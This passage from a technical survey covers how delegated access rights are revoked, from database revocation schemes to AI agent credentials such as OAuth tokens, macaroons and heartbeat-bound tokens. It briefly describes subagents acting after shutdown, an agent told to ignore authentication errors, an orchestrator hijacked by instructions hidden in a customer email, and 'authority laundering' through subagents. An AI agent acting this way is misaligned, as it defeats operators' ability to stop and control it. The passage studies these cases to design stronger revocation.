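A weak revocation deletes a grant. At the other two levels, the system issues a denial and leaves the grants on record, so strong deletes no longer exist. A resilient denial blocks earlier and later grants, while a non-resilient one blocks only earlier grants. Each revocation can also be local or global, which gives ten kinds.

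Denials count only while their issuers have the authority to make them. When A withdraws C's power to make strong revocations, C's denial against B stops working and A's original grant to B takes effect again. This is why the Access from Revocation postulate makes an exception for that power.

The rules also fix the case in which B grants C a right that C already holds directly from A, just before A revokes B's own right. A's denial blocks only chains that run through B, so C keeps access through A's direct grant whichever command comes first.

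The strong level introduces a new difficulty because a user can revoke the power from which his own derives. Suppose A gives B the power to make strong revocations, B passes it to C, and C passes it to D. D then uses it to take that power away from B. If D's revocation takes effect, B, C and D all lose the power, so D had no authority to make the revocation. If it doesn't take effect, D still has the power, so the revocation should take effect. The 2015 rules exclude such loops, while the 2017 rules treat the undecided rights as absent until somebody resolves the conflict.

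### Suspending E under the repaired rules

To make local revocations independent of timing, Cramer and Casini add what they call bridges. A bridge stands in for the suspended user in the grant graph but can't issue commands. In the chain from A through B, D and E to G, it works as follows:

1. A suspends E with a strong local resilient revocation. The system records the denial and creates a bridge for E.
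2. It copies D's grant to E so that the bridge receives it too, and copies E's grant to G so that the bridge also supports G. E can no longer read T, but G can, through A, B, D and the bridge.
3. B deletes D's right. D no longer has any support, so the bridge has none either, and G loses the right.

If B acts first, the chain breaks at D and G loses the right immediately. When A then suspends E, the new bridge has no support to pass on. G ends up without access in both cases.

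Bridges also avoid making A the recorded grantor of a right that E gave to G. But neither the bridge nor E can now remove G's right, so somebody further up has to issue a denial against G.

### The 2015 logic of trust

The 2015 paper by Cramer, Ambrossio and Van Hertum had already set a more ambitious test, which was to derive the right revocation from the revoker's reasons. Ambrossio explains in his thesis that the revoker's reason has two parts, her current trust in the user and her trust in the grants the user has already made. Each can be strong trust, neither trust nor distrust, weak distrust or strong distrust. Weak distrust means she has some grounds for suspicion but accepts that she may be wrong.

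Her trust in the earlier grants must be at least as high as her trust in the user now, which leaves ten of the sixteen combinations. One of them calls for a grant and the other nine for revocations, sometimes several at once. Ambrossio's four scenarios come out like this:

| What the revoker knows | Trust in the user now | Trust in earlier grants | Revocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user leaked information | strong distrust | strong distrust | global, resilient |
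| The user is leaving for a rival company | strong distrust | strong trust | local, resilient |
| The user may have taken a bribe | weak distrust | weak distrust | global, non-resilient |
| She doesn't remember the user | neither | neither | weak global delete |

In the first three cases, the revoker uses the predecessor-takes-precedence level and adds a strong revocation if she has the power to make one. An employee who changes jobs would probably fit a fifth combination, in which the revoker neither trusts nor distrusts the employee now but still trusts the earlier grants. This combination calls for a weak local delete.

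The logic treats each grant as a public announcement of trust. If A announces that B is a good judge of whom to trust, and B announces trust in D, then A implicitly trusts D. A user should have access exactly when the owner trusts that user, directly or through such a chain. To test a set of rules, the authors replaced every grant and revocation with an announcement of the reason behind it, then checked whether the users with access were those the owner trusts according to the logic. They proved that the 2001 rules fail this test and that the 2015 rules pass it, provided nobody creates a loop of strong revocations.

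The proof is only as convincing as the logic, which has dozens of axioms and many debatable design choices. Cramer and Casini wanted postulates that readers could judge more easily. Timing Indifference also exposed a fault in the 2015 local revocations that using the logic had not revealed. But the logic rules out some systems that the four postulates allow, such as one that ignores every revocation, because the owner's announced distrust would have no effect on access.

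### Two denials against the same user

In 2016, Cramer and colleagues described a more serious case of access that should have ended. In the eight-grant example, E received the right from D, who received it from both B and C. Suppose B and C each issue a strong global negative, in the 2001 sense, against E.

D has the right from both B and C, so it does not depend on either one alone. Under the 2001 rules, then, neither denial affects D's grant, and E can still read T. Yet every chain from A to E passes through someone who has denied E access. The later formalization by Aucher and colleagues has the same fault.

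The 2015 rules avoid it by counting a chain only if nobody in it has denied anyone later in it. Formally, a valid chain is a sequence v₀, …, vₙ that starts with the owner, where each vᵢ has made a grant to vᵢ₊₁ and no vᵢ has issued a denial against any vⱼ with i ≤ j. Neither E nor G has such a chain.

This safer rule makes access checks much harder. The system can't just record that D has access and work onward from there, because a later user's access may depend on whether the chain reached D through B or through C. Checking a given chain is quick, but Cramer and colleagues proved that deciding whether a valid one exists is NP-complete. Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a grant graph, where each true-or-false choice becomes a fork between two users and denials block later steps that contradict an earlier choice. A valid chain through the graph is a solution to the puzzle. Under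 the 2001 rules, the time a check takes grows only with the square of the number of users.

Weems's NP-complete problem concerned the removal of useless records, which a system can skip. This one can arise whenever somebody tries to open a file. Cramer and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with it:

- The system can limit every chain to a fixed length *m*. With *n* users, a check then takes time proportional to at most *nᵐ*, which is still a lot if *m* is large.
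- It can arrange users in a hierarchy where everyone has one direct boss. Only the direct boss can grant a right, but anyone higher up can deny it. Each user then has only one possible chain, so checks are fast, but nobody can have a second source.
- It can treat denials by anyone other than the owner as temporary. B can block E immediately but has to report the reason to A, who either issues a denial personally or has B's removed.

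The third option suits an organization that wants to act quickly against a leak and still allow multiple grantors. When only the owner's denials are in force, the system can update its list of authorized users before anyone requests access, in time that grows at most with the cube of the number of users. While B's denial awaits A's decision, a difficult search could still delay some requests, so this option depends on A responding promptly.

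The repaired rules of 2017 use the same test for predecessor-takes-precedence denials, so they have the same worst case. A system that offered only weak and strong revocations would avoid it, because neither depends on who comes first in a chain. But the system would then have to let anyone who needs more than a weak revocation override everybody.

### Later work

The repairs seem to have had little influence outside this group. In January 2025, the publisher's page for *A Logic of Trust for Reasoning about Delegation and Revocation* listed four citing works, the latest from 2019, and Cramer co-wrote three of them. Even the 2019 knowledge base system by Cramer and colleagues used the original eight schemes.

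## How delegated authority is revoked in AI agent systems, 2025 and 2026

A database keeps its grants in one catalog and checks it before giving anyone access, but AI agents often have to work without such a catalog. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by calling other software. It may start subagents, which act on authority it gives them. Agents usually prove their authority with tokens, which are pieces of data that specify what the holder may do and carry the issuer's digital signature. A service in another organization can check the signature and grant access without contacting the issuer.

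This removes two things System R relied on. No single list contains all the grants, so a revoker cannot search for grants further down the chain. And if the issuer deletes its own record of a grant, a service that never checks that record keeps accepting the token.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that starts 50 subagents to repair a company's software. Each has a token that lets it change the code for an hour. When the assistant begins to produce code with security flaws, the operator shuts it down, but the subagents carry on until their tokens expire. Deochake calls them zombie agents.

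### Revoking an OAuth token

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for such tokens. It lets an application use a person's account with another service without learning the password. An authorization server issues two kinds of token. The application sends an access token to the service it wants to use. A refresh token usually lasts longer, and the application can exchange it for new access tokens.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines how an application can have its token revoked. The application sends the token to the authorization server, which checks that it issued the token to that application and then invalidates it. The grantee therefore initiates the revocation, whereas in SQL the grantor does. The standard is meant for events such as logging out or uninstalling an application,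 and in general it does not try to counter token theft. The account's owner can also withdraw a grant, but the standard does not specify how.

Whether the revocation cascades depends on the server:

| Token given back | Effect on related tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Refresh token | The server should also end all access tokens from the same grant, if it can revoke access tokens at all |
| Access token | The server may also end the refresh token |

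Lodderstedt and colleagues saw no problem for applications in servers following different policies, because an application must always be prepared for a token to stop working. But someone trying to shut down an agent needs to know whether its other tokens have stopped working too, and the server's reply doesn't include this. The server reports success even if the token was already invalid, whereas the SQL-92 draft has a warning for a REVOKE that matches nothing.

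How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on the kind of access token. Some tokens are only reference numbers that the service has to look up with the authorization server, so the server can reject them as soon as they are revoked. Others contain everything the service needs, so they work until they expire unless the authorization server notifies the service of the revocation by some method outside the standard.

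*Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a single request that names a user and makes the authorization server start revoking all of that user's tokens. This is useful if somebody has taken over the user's account, but it is a drastic way to stop one agent, because every other agent working for that user also loses access. The request also covers only one authorization server.

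### Tokens exchanged for other tokens

An agent can get a token for a subagent through token exchange, which *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) standardized. The agent sends its own token to an authorization server and receives a new one, which may have fewer rights or be for a different service.

The standard has no general rule on whether revoking the first token also revokes the second. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that doesn't closely link the two tokens. They say passing on a revocation may be desirable, but leave it to each implementation or deployment. A server that does only what the standard requires may therefore leave a subagent's token working after the parent's is revoked, much as MySQL keeps the grants a user made to others when that user's own privileges are revoked. The main difference is that the token normally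 expires.

A refresh token can postpone that. Under the standard, servers typically do not issue one in an exchange, but they may when an application needs access after the original credential becomes invalid.

In February 2026, Chiradeep, a participant in the IETF's OAuth mailing list, pointed out two gaps in revoking delegated access. Suppose Alice lets agent X act for her, and X delegates to Y and Z. If Alice withdraws her consent, a server that checks consent will stop X from delegating again, but Y and Z can use their existing tokens until those expire. If Y also has a refresh token, it can keep getting new access tokens unless the server checks Alice's consent at every renewal, as Chiradeep proposed.

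Jeff Lombardo, a security specialist at Amazon Web Services, agreed about the existing tokens but replied that OAuth already has remedies. A service can ask the server about each token or check a published list of revoked ones, and organizations can notify each other of revocations through a system called Shared Signals. He thought operators should choose among these according to their own risks. Chiradeep answered that they can do so only if they know the risks, and asked the IETF at least to name them. His request seems modest, since someone who implements token exchange as written could easily assume that revocation cascades.

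Even direct revocation can fail. Red Hat's bug report *Cannot revoke access token generated by Standard Token Exchange* describes exchanged access tokens that the revocation endpoint in version 26.4.0 of the Keycloak authorization server could not revoke.

A July 2026 draft submitted to the IETF combines token exchange with other OAuth standards. The design is meant to provide "real-time cascading revocation" without changing existing authorization servers, and it hides the underlying OAuth tokens from the agents. An intermediary presumably has to hold those tokens and stop using them after a revocation, like the caretaker program that Redell considered in 1974.

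### Tokens that agents narrow themselves

Token exchange requires a call to a server for every subagent. Some token formats let the holder make a copy without contacting anyone and give it only part of the original's authority, which is called attenuation.

Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let a holder add restrictions to a token using a keyed checksum called HMAC. The issuer chooses a secret key *k* and computes s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier). To give a subagent the same token with a restriction c₁, such as "read only", an agent computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) and passes on the identifier, c₁ and s₁, but not s₀. The subagent can add another restriction in the same way, but it can't remove c₁ because it can't work out s₀ from s₁. A service that knows *k* can check the token by recomputing the series.

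The issuer takes no part in making the copies and may never learn how many exist. It can still revoke them all at once, without finding each one, because they share an identifier that the service can reject. Cutting off one subagent is harder. If B has made separate copies for D and J, the issuer can stop only D if it knows which restriction or label distinguishes D's copy. If B never added one, the two copies may be identical.

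A macaroon can also require a recent statement from a third party, for example that a user still works for the company. Deochake notes that such a statement, once issued, remains valid until it expires.

Asor (2026) objects in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* that every service checking macaroons must have the key used to make them. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can check tokens without being able to create them. But Biscuit also lets holders copy tokens offline, so the issuer still doesn't know who has one.

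*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) calls revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" if services check tokens purely offline. It suggests having tokens expire after about five minutes, or including in each token a reference to its parent so that a service can check every token up the chain. Both bring back some of the communication that offline checking was meant to avoid.

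### Checking every link in the chain

Asor combines offline narrowing with a check of every link. The proposal is the first version of an individual Internet-Draft, dated August 27, 2026 and expiring in February 2027. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not adopted this one as a standard.

Each token in the chain contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its parent token. A token must permit no more than its parent and expire no later. The first token sets a maximum chain length, for which Asor suggests a low number such as five.

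Suppose A issues a token to agent B, which makes one for D, which makes one for E. When E wants to use a service, the service has to do the following:

1. It checks the signatures on all three tokens and confirms that A, whom it trusts, issued the first.
2. It checks that each later token contains the hash of the one before it and permits no more.
3. It checks that no token has expired and that E holds the private key belonging to the last one.
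4. It looks up each token in the status list that the token refers to, and refuses access if any of them appears there as revoked.

If A revokes B's token, E also loses access, because B's token is part of E's chain. The draft leaves the revocation of a whole sub-chain to local policy, but a service that follows these steps has to refuse E whatever that policy is.

However, the cascade also depends on whether tokens refer to status lists, which is optional, and on how often services update any copies they keep of those lists. A token without a reference can't be revoked separately before it expires. If a service updates its copy every five minutes, it may accept a token for almost five minutes after the revocation appears in the list. Asor recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for tokens at the end of a chain, so that systems can rely mainly on expiry rather than revocation.

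*Provable Authority* (2026) also points out that a valid signature and expiry date don't show that a token is still in force. Under its rules, the acceptable age of a status report depends on the report's source and the risk of the transaction. A service might accept an hour-old status list before showing someone a document but require a live status check before making a payment.

As in Redell's capability system, each token has only one parent. If D has tokens from both B and C, E's access depends on which token D used to delegate to E.

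### Credentials that need a regular signal

Deochake proposes credentials that stop working unless the parent agent regularly confirms that it is still running. The parent sends a signed message, called a heartbeat, at a fixed interval:

1. Every Δₕ seconds, the parent signs a heartbeat that contains the number of the current interval and sends it to its subagents.
2. When a subagent wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The subagent signs this number together with the latest heartbeat.
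3. The service checks both signatures and confirms that the subagent belongs to that parent. It also compares the heartbeat's interval with its own clock, and refuses access if the heartbeat is too old.

To revoke the subagents' authority, an operator only has to stop the parent agent. Nobody has to notify the subagents or the service, which needs only the parent's public key and a clock.

The time during which a subagent can still get access, W_z, has an upper limit:

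W_z ≤ W_max + Δₕ + ε

Here W_max is the maximum age of a heartbeat, and ε is the maximum difference between the clocks. Deochake recommends a 10-second interval and uses a maximum age of 30 seconds. A heartbeat from the interval between seconds 100 and 110 then counts as fresh during that interval and the next three, until second 140. If the parent stops at second 100, just after signing, its subagents have 40 seconds left, compared with 31 if it stops at second 109. A service whose clock is one second slow could extend the limit to 41 seconds, while a fast clock shortens it.

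If the parent starts again, its subagents regain access without new credentials. Stopping heartbeats therefore works like a temporary denial, and anyone who can restart the parent can undo the revocation.

The design has several weaknesses:

- To revoke one subagent, the parent stops sending it heartbeats. But all subagents of one parent use the same heartbeat, so the excluded one could get it from another subagent or intercept it on the network.
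- If somebody steals the parent's signing key, they can produce heartbeats indefinitely. The operator then has to tell every service to reject that key, which requires a working network.
- If heartbeats fail to arrive for 40 seconds, legitimate subagents stop too. Deochake suggests sending some in advance. But if subagents already have the next three, the limit rises from 40 to 70 seconds.
- In the version for OAuth, tokens can last 24 hours because the heartbeat is supposed to limit their use. A service that checks only the token and ignores the heartbeat would accept it all day.

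### What the heartbeat tests measured

Deochake ran the main tests on one Apple workstation. Some simulated only the protocol. In others, agents based on the language model GPT-4o-mini read files, reviewed code, queried a database and ran commands in an isolated environment.

| Test | Stated limit | Longest access after the parent stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heartbeat every 2 seconds | 8 s | 7.8 s |
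| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | 40 s | 39.2 s |
| Three levels of agents | 8 s | 8.16 s |
| Five workers using GPT-4o-mini | 20 s | 11.9 s |
| 49 agents on four levels | 20 s | 16.0 s |

The three-level test exceeded its limit slightly, although the paper counts it as passed. A measurement delay could explain 0.16 seconds, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

The 49-agent test had one agent at the top, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake stopped the top agent, all 48 others lost access. The longest delay was 16.0 seconds for both coordinators and workers and 15.4 seconds for sub-workers, so the delay did not grow with depth.

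This result matters because a coordinator could keep sending heartbeats to its workers after the top agent stops. If each level stopped only when its own parent's heartbeats ran out, the delays could total 60 seconds over three levels. The algorithm printed in the paper checks only the direct parent's heartbeat. But according to the paper, the number of signatures to check grows with depth, so services apparently have to check a heartbeat from every level.

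Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, based on comparing the 40-second limit with the full lifetime of a one-hour token that nobody can revoke early. Against a five-minute certificate, the improvement would be less than eightfold. A service that can reach its authorization server could check a token at every request, which might end access sooner than either the 40-second limit or the five-minute certificate.

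In the test with five workers, Deochake stopped their parent and counted the tool calls they made afterward. With ordinary OAuth tokens, the workers made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for almost an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls before losing access, which may still be too many for an operator trying to stop an agent that has just damaged a database.

Deochake also gave an agent a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep working. When the only safeguards were safety filters in the agent's software, it completed 20 calls after the revocation. With heartbeats, it tried 10 more calls after its access had ended, and the service refused them all. This shows the value of checking access outside the agent, though any other check by the service would presumably have stopped those calls too, once the service knew about the revocation.

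### Limits on operations and keys

When a credential expires after a set time, a fast agent can do more damage with it than a slow one. An agent that performs 100 operations a second can complete 4,000 in 40 seconds. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) therefore proposes credentials that expire after a fixed number of operations. With a limit of 50, an agent would have to request authority again after 50 operations, however fast it works, and the request would be refused if its authority had been revoked.

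In 120 simulated runs, no agent exceeded its operation limit. Compared with a time limit, the operation limit reduced unauthorized operations 120-fold in one scenario and 184-fold in another, though these ratios depend on the agent speeds and credential lifetimes chosen. The limit applies to each credential separately, so an agent with ten credentials could perform 500 operations. The paper recommends operation limits for agents that perform more than about 10 operations a second.

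*Agent Authenticator* (2026) revokes authority by destroying the agent's keys. Secure hardware on the agent's device holds a separate key for each service, and an access token works only with that service's key. When an administrator revokes the agent at its identity provider, the provider notifies the device through Shared Signals and the device destroys the keys. The agent then can't use even an unexpired token, and the services don't need to be notified. But if the notification to the device is lost, the agent can keep using its tokens until some other limit applies, whereas an agent that depends on heartbeats loses access when they fail to arrive.

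### Agents with several parents in several organizations

Heartbeats and token chains assume that each agent has one parent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, consider agents that several others have authorized, possibly in different organizations. Their rule is the same path test that SQL uses. If G is the grant graph and *e* is the revoked grant, the agents that lose their authority are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

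This means every agent that a chain from a trusted source reached before the revocation and that no chain reaches afterward.

Liu and colleagues show how simpler methods fail. When B revokes D in the eight-grant example, a system that cuts off everyone below the revoked grant would stop D, E, F and G, despite C's grant to D. A system with access to only one organization's grants could revoke D but miss E if E works in another organization. Simultaneous revocations cause another error. If B and C both revoke D and the system evaluates each command separately, neither appears to remove anybody, but together they leave D, E, F and G without authority.

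In VERA, each organization signs its grants and revocations, and services check them against public keys they already have, without consulting a central server for each decision. To check that no grant is missing, a service also needs a signed list of all the grants each revoked agent has received and a signed list of all authorized agents. Those lists amount to a catalog again, although every service can keep its own copy. VERA does not specify how new revocations reach the services, so a service with an old copy may still accept a revoked agent.

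The team ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each on LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of the combinations, at least one agent had several parents, and in eight, agents from different organizations shared a subagent. VERA preserved the authority of shared agents in all 320 cases where the simple cascade would have removed it, though because of the repeated runs these are probably only about 16 different cases.

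### Work that continues after revocation

Revoking an agent's access doesn't necessarily stop work the agent has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that reserves something with a provider and puts a message in a queue for another program. The operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's process end. The other program then reads the message and completes the reservation. It doesn't need the revoked token, because the queue has already accepted the message.

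System R had a milder form of this problem. A transaction could continue after a revocation, but the database could detect when the transaction ended. An agent's queued work may be spread over several providers, none of which can see all of it. A confirmation from one server therefore shows little about the others, a point that *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) makes in its title.

In Zhu and Wang's solution, each provider installs a "fence", a check at the last point where it can still refuse an action, and then reports everything it accepted before the fence was in place. A coordinator collects these reports and accounts for messages still in transit. It then concludes that the old authority can have no further effect, that some work is still active, or that the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never counts as success. A program that also has authority from somebody else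 can continue under that authority once the system has recorded the change.

In the tests, which used no outside providers, the system accepted late actions when the operator had only cancelled the task or retired the authority, but rejected them when fences were in place. The method needs providers' cooperation, so it cannot give a positive answer about a provider that offers no way to check or block its pending work.

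Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, add that no system can avoid this race entirely, because a request and a revocation can always cross in transit. Their text is an editor's draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, with no ratified version. They recommend that services check current authority before each action and refuse the action if they cannot check, except where designers have justified a different choice.

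They also describe "ghost execution", in which an agent keeps acting after its task is finished because its credentials are still valid. Heartbeats would not prevent this while the parent is running, and a status list would still list the credentials as valid. Somebody has to notice that the task is over and revoke the authority, or the token has to expire.

### Stolen tokens at Drift and Vercel

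In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat tool owned by Salesloft, to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google's Threat Intelligence Group dated the thefts from August 8 to at least August 18. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

This stopped the attackers from using those tokens, but Drift also had tokens for other services. On August 28, Google reported that the attackers had used some of them to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked the tokens for Drift's connection to Workspace email and advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Salesforce could revoke only the tokens for its own service, so each other service had to act separately.

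The attackers had also searched the copied data for passwords and cloud access keys. Revoking Drift's tokens had no effect on these credentials, because they did not derive from the tokens. Each affected company had to find out which of its secrets were in the data and replace them. Griffiths and Wade had excluded copied data from their 1976 scheme, but such data can give an attacker new access if it contains credentials.

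*The Revocation Horizon* uses a later theft to argue for measurable limits such as Deochake's. According to the article, malware infected a computer in February 2026 at Context.ai, a maker of AI office software, and the attackers took its customers' OAuth tokens. One token came from an employee of the software company Vercel, who had approved "Allow All" permissions. In April, Vercel disclosed that an attacker had used the stolen access to enter its Google Workspace.

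The article treats those two months as revocation time and compares them with Deochake's limit. (It estimates that a 90-fold reduction would leave a window of hours, but for a one-hour token the result is 40 seconds.) The comparison is misleading because for much of that time apparently nobody knew there was anything to revoke. Deochake's limit explicitly excludes detection time and starts only when an operator stops the parent. Until then, heartbeats would have continued and the stolen access could have kept working. An expiry date on the employee's approval, or narrower permissions, would have limited the damage even if nobody had noticed the theft.

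## Which revocation semantics suit authority that agents pass to subagents

Token lifetimes, status lists and heartbeats determine only how soon an agent loses its authority after a revocation. To decide which other agents should lose theirs, a system still has to choose among the rules that databases and role-based models already offer.

Suppose Mia runs an online shop and owns its order database. She grants O, an orchestrator (an agent that divides a task among others), the right to update order records so that it can process returns. O grants the same right to two subagents, S1, which checks the returned goods, and S2, which corrects the stock and pays refunds. S1 grants it to T, a tool agent that carries out database updates. T also received the right from P, a second orchestrator that Mia authorized to handle invoices. Every agent can pass the right on.

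Mia now revokes O's right:

| Revocation | O | S1 and S2 | T | Can another agent give O the right again? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cascading | loses it | lose it | keeps it, from P | yes, P or T |
| Non-cascading | loses it | keep it, now from Mia | keeps it, from S1 and P | yes, any of them |
| RESTRICT | keeps it | keep it | keeps it | O never lost it |
| Strong global delete (2001) | loses it | lose it | loses it | yes, P |
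| Global and resilient (2017) | loses it | lose it | keeps it, from P | not while the denial stands |

P keeps its own right in every row. T loses the right under the 2001 strong delete because that scheme treats every agent that loses a grant as a new target, and P got its authority from Mia. T would keep the right under the repaired rules of Cramer and Casini.

### Three reasons for revoking O

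If the returns are finished, S1 and S2 have nothing left to do, so a cascade interrupts no work. T should keep P's grant because the invoices continue. But Mia may still want O for another job. Ardur, a specification for agent credentials, ties each delegation to one mission, and revocation applies to the mission. Mia could end the returns mission and all delegations under it while O continues with a different mission. This works only if she defines missions narrowly, since one as broad as "customer service" would never end.

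Now suppose a new version, O2, replaces O. S1 and S2 have done nothing wrong and may be halfway through a return. A non-cascading revocation keeps them working but makes Mia their grantor, so if only grantors can revoke, O2 can't take back the rights of the subagents it supervises. It would be better for Mia to authorize O2, let O2 authorize S1 and S2, and only then revoke O with a cascade. S1's grant to T also survives under the path test, but it wouldn't under System R's timestamp rule, which would leave T with only P's grant.

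Under rules that keep inactive grants on record, like those of Cramer and Casini, authorizing O2 under O's old identity would also revive O's grants to S1 and S2, including any mistaken ones. AIAM-1, a draft standard for managing the identities and permissions of AI agents, forbids reviving grants this way. Under its revocation chapter, AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026), nobody may reinstate a revoked grant, and a new one has to go through the full policy check.

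The third possibility is that O has misbehaved, perhaps by following instructions hidden in a customer's email and having S2 refund goods that nobody returned. O's choice of subagents and its orders to them are suspect, so Mia should use a global revocation. It should also be resilient, so that P or T can't restore O's right. The 2015 logic of trust leads to the same choice for a user who has leaked information.

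However, Mia may only suspect O. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that the system automatically invalidate active tokens across the delegation chain as soon as an agent's reputation score drops suddenly or a monitoring system flags its behavior. A false alarm about O would then stop S1 and S2 as well, and anyone who could make O look suspicious could shut down the returns process.

*Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use, so a system can restrict subagents before revoking anything. Ardur has a "suspended" status, under which services refuse a mission's credentials until a later check finds them valid again. When there is only a suspicion, suspending the returns mission seems best. It stops O, S1 and S2 as a cascade would, but if the alarm was false, Mia can undo it without anyone issuing new grants.

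### Should the cascade be the default?

Several recent proposals for agents make revocation recursive. AIAM-1 requires delegated rights to end all the way down the chain when the authority behind them ends. *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems* (Sato, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, specifies a cascade that revokes a credential and all its descendants in the same step.

RESTRICT seemed the safer default for someone typing SQL commands, but the case for cascading is stronger with agents. Under RESTRICT, a misbehaving O could keep its right by not revoking the rights it gave S1 and S2, and it can make many more changes than a person could while Mia waits. A cascade is also less disruptive with agents, because a working orchestrator can authorize new subagents in seconds.

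The strongest objection to cascading revocation is that it can interrupt a task partway through. S2 may have put the returned goods back into stock but not yet paid the refund, so the customer has neither the goods nor the money. AIAM-1 requires the system to deny even actions that S2 has submitted but that have not yet been executed. AEGIS acknowledges that agents may be in the middle of plans with irreversible steps, but its revocation rules include no procedure for finishing or reversing those plans.

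Sato's draft deals with part of this problem. Designers mark "natural breakpoints" in a task, where no irreversible action is in progress. Revocation doesn't wait for a breakpoint, but the system uses breakpoints to classify how the work ended. If S2 had taken an irreversible step and not finished, a person has to review the case and so finds out about the missing refund. When the task is done or a new version is taking over, Mia can wait for a breakpoint before she revokes. If S2 is paying fraudulent refunds, waiting would do more harm than leaving a return half-finished.

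According to AEGIS's *Delegation and Principal Chains* (2026), AIAM-1 also lets an agent exempt a delegation from the cascade for work that must continue, if the agent declares and justifies the exemption when delegating. An organization's policies can forbid such exemptions. The exemption conflicts with the chapter on revocation, which does not allow delegated authority to continue once its source has lost that authority.

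The exemption also lets the wrong party decide whether revocation cascades. O decides when delegating, before anyone knows why Mia will revoke, and a hijacked O could exempt S2 from the cascade meant to stop it. Bertino and colleagues left the choice to the revoker, who knows the reason. O's declaration would be safer as a request that Mia could overrule. AIAM-1's kill switch, an emergency command that stops an agent completely, apparently overrides the declaration, since it revokes all of the agent's delegations and its rules mention no exemption.

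### Should T keep the right it has from P?

Under AIAM-1, a revocation must not affect grants that a subagent holds independently of the revoked source. The rule Liu and colleagues propose in VERA has the same effect for T. Without it, Mia would also stop her invoices when she ended a returns task.

Agents with several sources of authority may be common. Liu and colleagues analyzed the code of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers and extracted 47 graphs, of which 31 contained a component with more than one parent. This evidence is only suggestive, because the graphs show how control can pass between components, not how authority was granted. When the team replayed recorded workflows, a cascade that stops every agent below the revoked grant gave the correct result for only 35.7 percent of 1,960 revocations.

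But keeping the right to update the database doesn't entitle T to finish every pending update. Suppose T has an update from S1 waiting when Mia revokes O. T may still update the database for P, but P never requested this update. Zhu and Wang warn that a shared agent could "launder" the revoked authority this way. Their protocol records the authority each piece of work relies on. If that authority is revoked, the work can continue only if the system explicitly moves it to another source that is sufficient by itself.

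That transfer shows that P's authority would be enough, but not that anyone still wants the work done. In an upgrade, T should probably finish S1's update. If O has misbehaved, T should discard the update, even though T keeps its right.

VERA's rule also assumes that any one grant is enough. If the shop required both S1 and P to approve T's access, revoking either grant should end it. Liu and colleagues exclude such joint approval, while Zhu and Wang allow it by recording the smallest sets of sources that would justify an action. For T, these would be O alone or P alone if either grant is enough, and O and P together if both are required.

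A more serious problem arises if O has misbehaved. After losing its own right, O can still ask T to make an update, because T has a valid right from P. AEGIS uses the term "authority laundering" for a similar tactic, in which an agent asks a subagent with broader rights to do what the agent itself may not. Of the revocations in the table, only the strong delete would prevent this, but it would also interrupt the invoices until P authorized T again.

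AIAM-1 lets policies block an action if the chain of requests leads back to an agent without the necessary right. T could then work for P but not for O. This depends on an accurate record of who made each request, and O could still try to get P to make the request on its behalf.

### Can another agent restore what Mia deleted?

Without a denial, another agent can grant O the right again. Similarly, if O revokes only S1's right, S1's sibling S2 can restore it with a single grant. A database user would probably have to be persuaded to do this, but an agent might do it routinely because another agent reported an error and needed the right to finish a task.

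Sato's draft makes this harder by limiting what subagents can do. By default, an orchestrator's subagents can't communicate directly with each other, so S2 would have to go through O. A subagent can start further subagents only if its record allows it, and the permitted depth shrinks at every level. The draft also describes each delegation as a strict subset of the delegator's authority, so if S1 and S2 had identical rights, S2 could never restore all of S1's. However, the formal rule requires only a subset, which would allow S2 to restore them all.

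In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, a guest post for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Karp argues that limits on delegation backfire. Suppose S1 needs T for one kind of update but doesn't fully trust it. If a depth limit prevents S1 from delegating a narrower right to T, S1 may share its own credential with T instead. T can then do everything S1 can, the log attributes T's actions to S1, and nobody can stop T without stopping S1.

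Even an agent that can't share its credential can forward requests on another agent's behalf. Karp therefore prefers a "Please do not delegate" policy that lets users make exceptions if they record a justification. Bucci and colleagues also warn that blocking redelegation leads to credential sharing, but Karp contributed to their draft, so this isn't independent support. Karp bases the argument on years of consulting and gives no measurements.

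The main weakness of this argument is its assumption that people want to follow the policy and break it only to get their work done. A hijacked O wouldn't be trying to follow the policy, and it could create delegations faster than anybody could read the justifications. But a depth limit wouldn't stop a hijacked O from sharing its credential either, unless secure hardware kept the key from being copied.

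Karp's objection to general limits on delegation doesn't apply to a denial against one agent. If Mia denies the right to O alone, P, T, S1 and S2 can't restore it to O, but they can still delegate narrower rights to anyone else. When one agent has misbehaved, this seems better than a depth limit for everyone.

### Revoking after the grantor has ended

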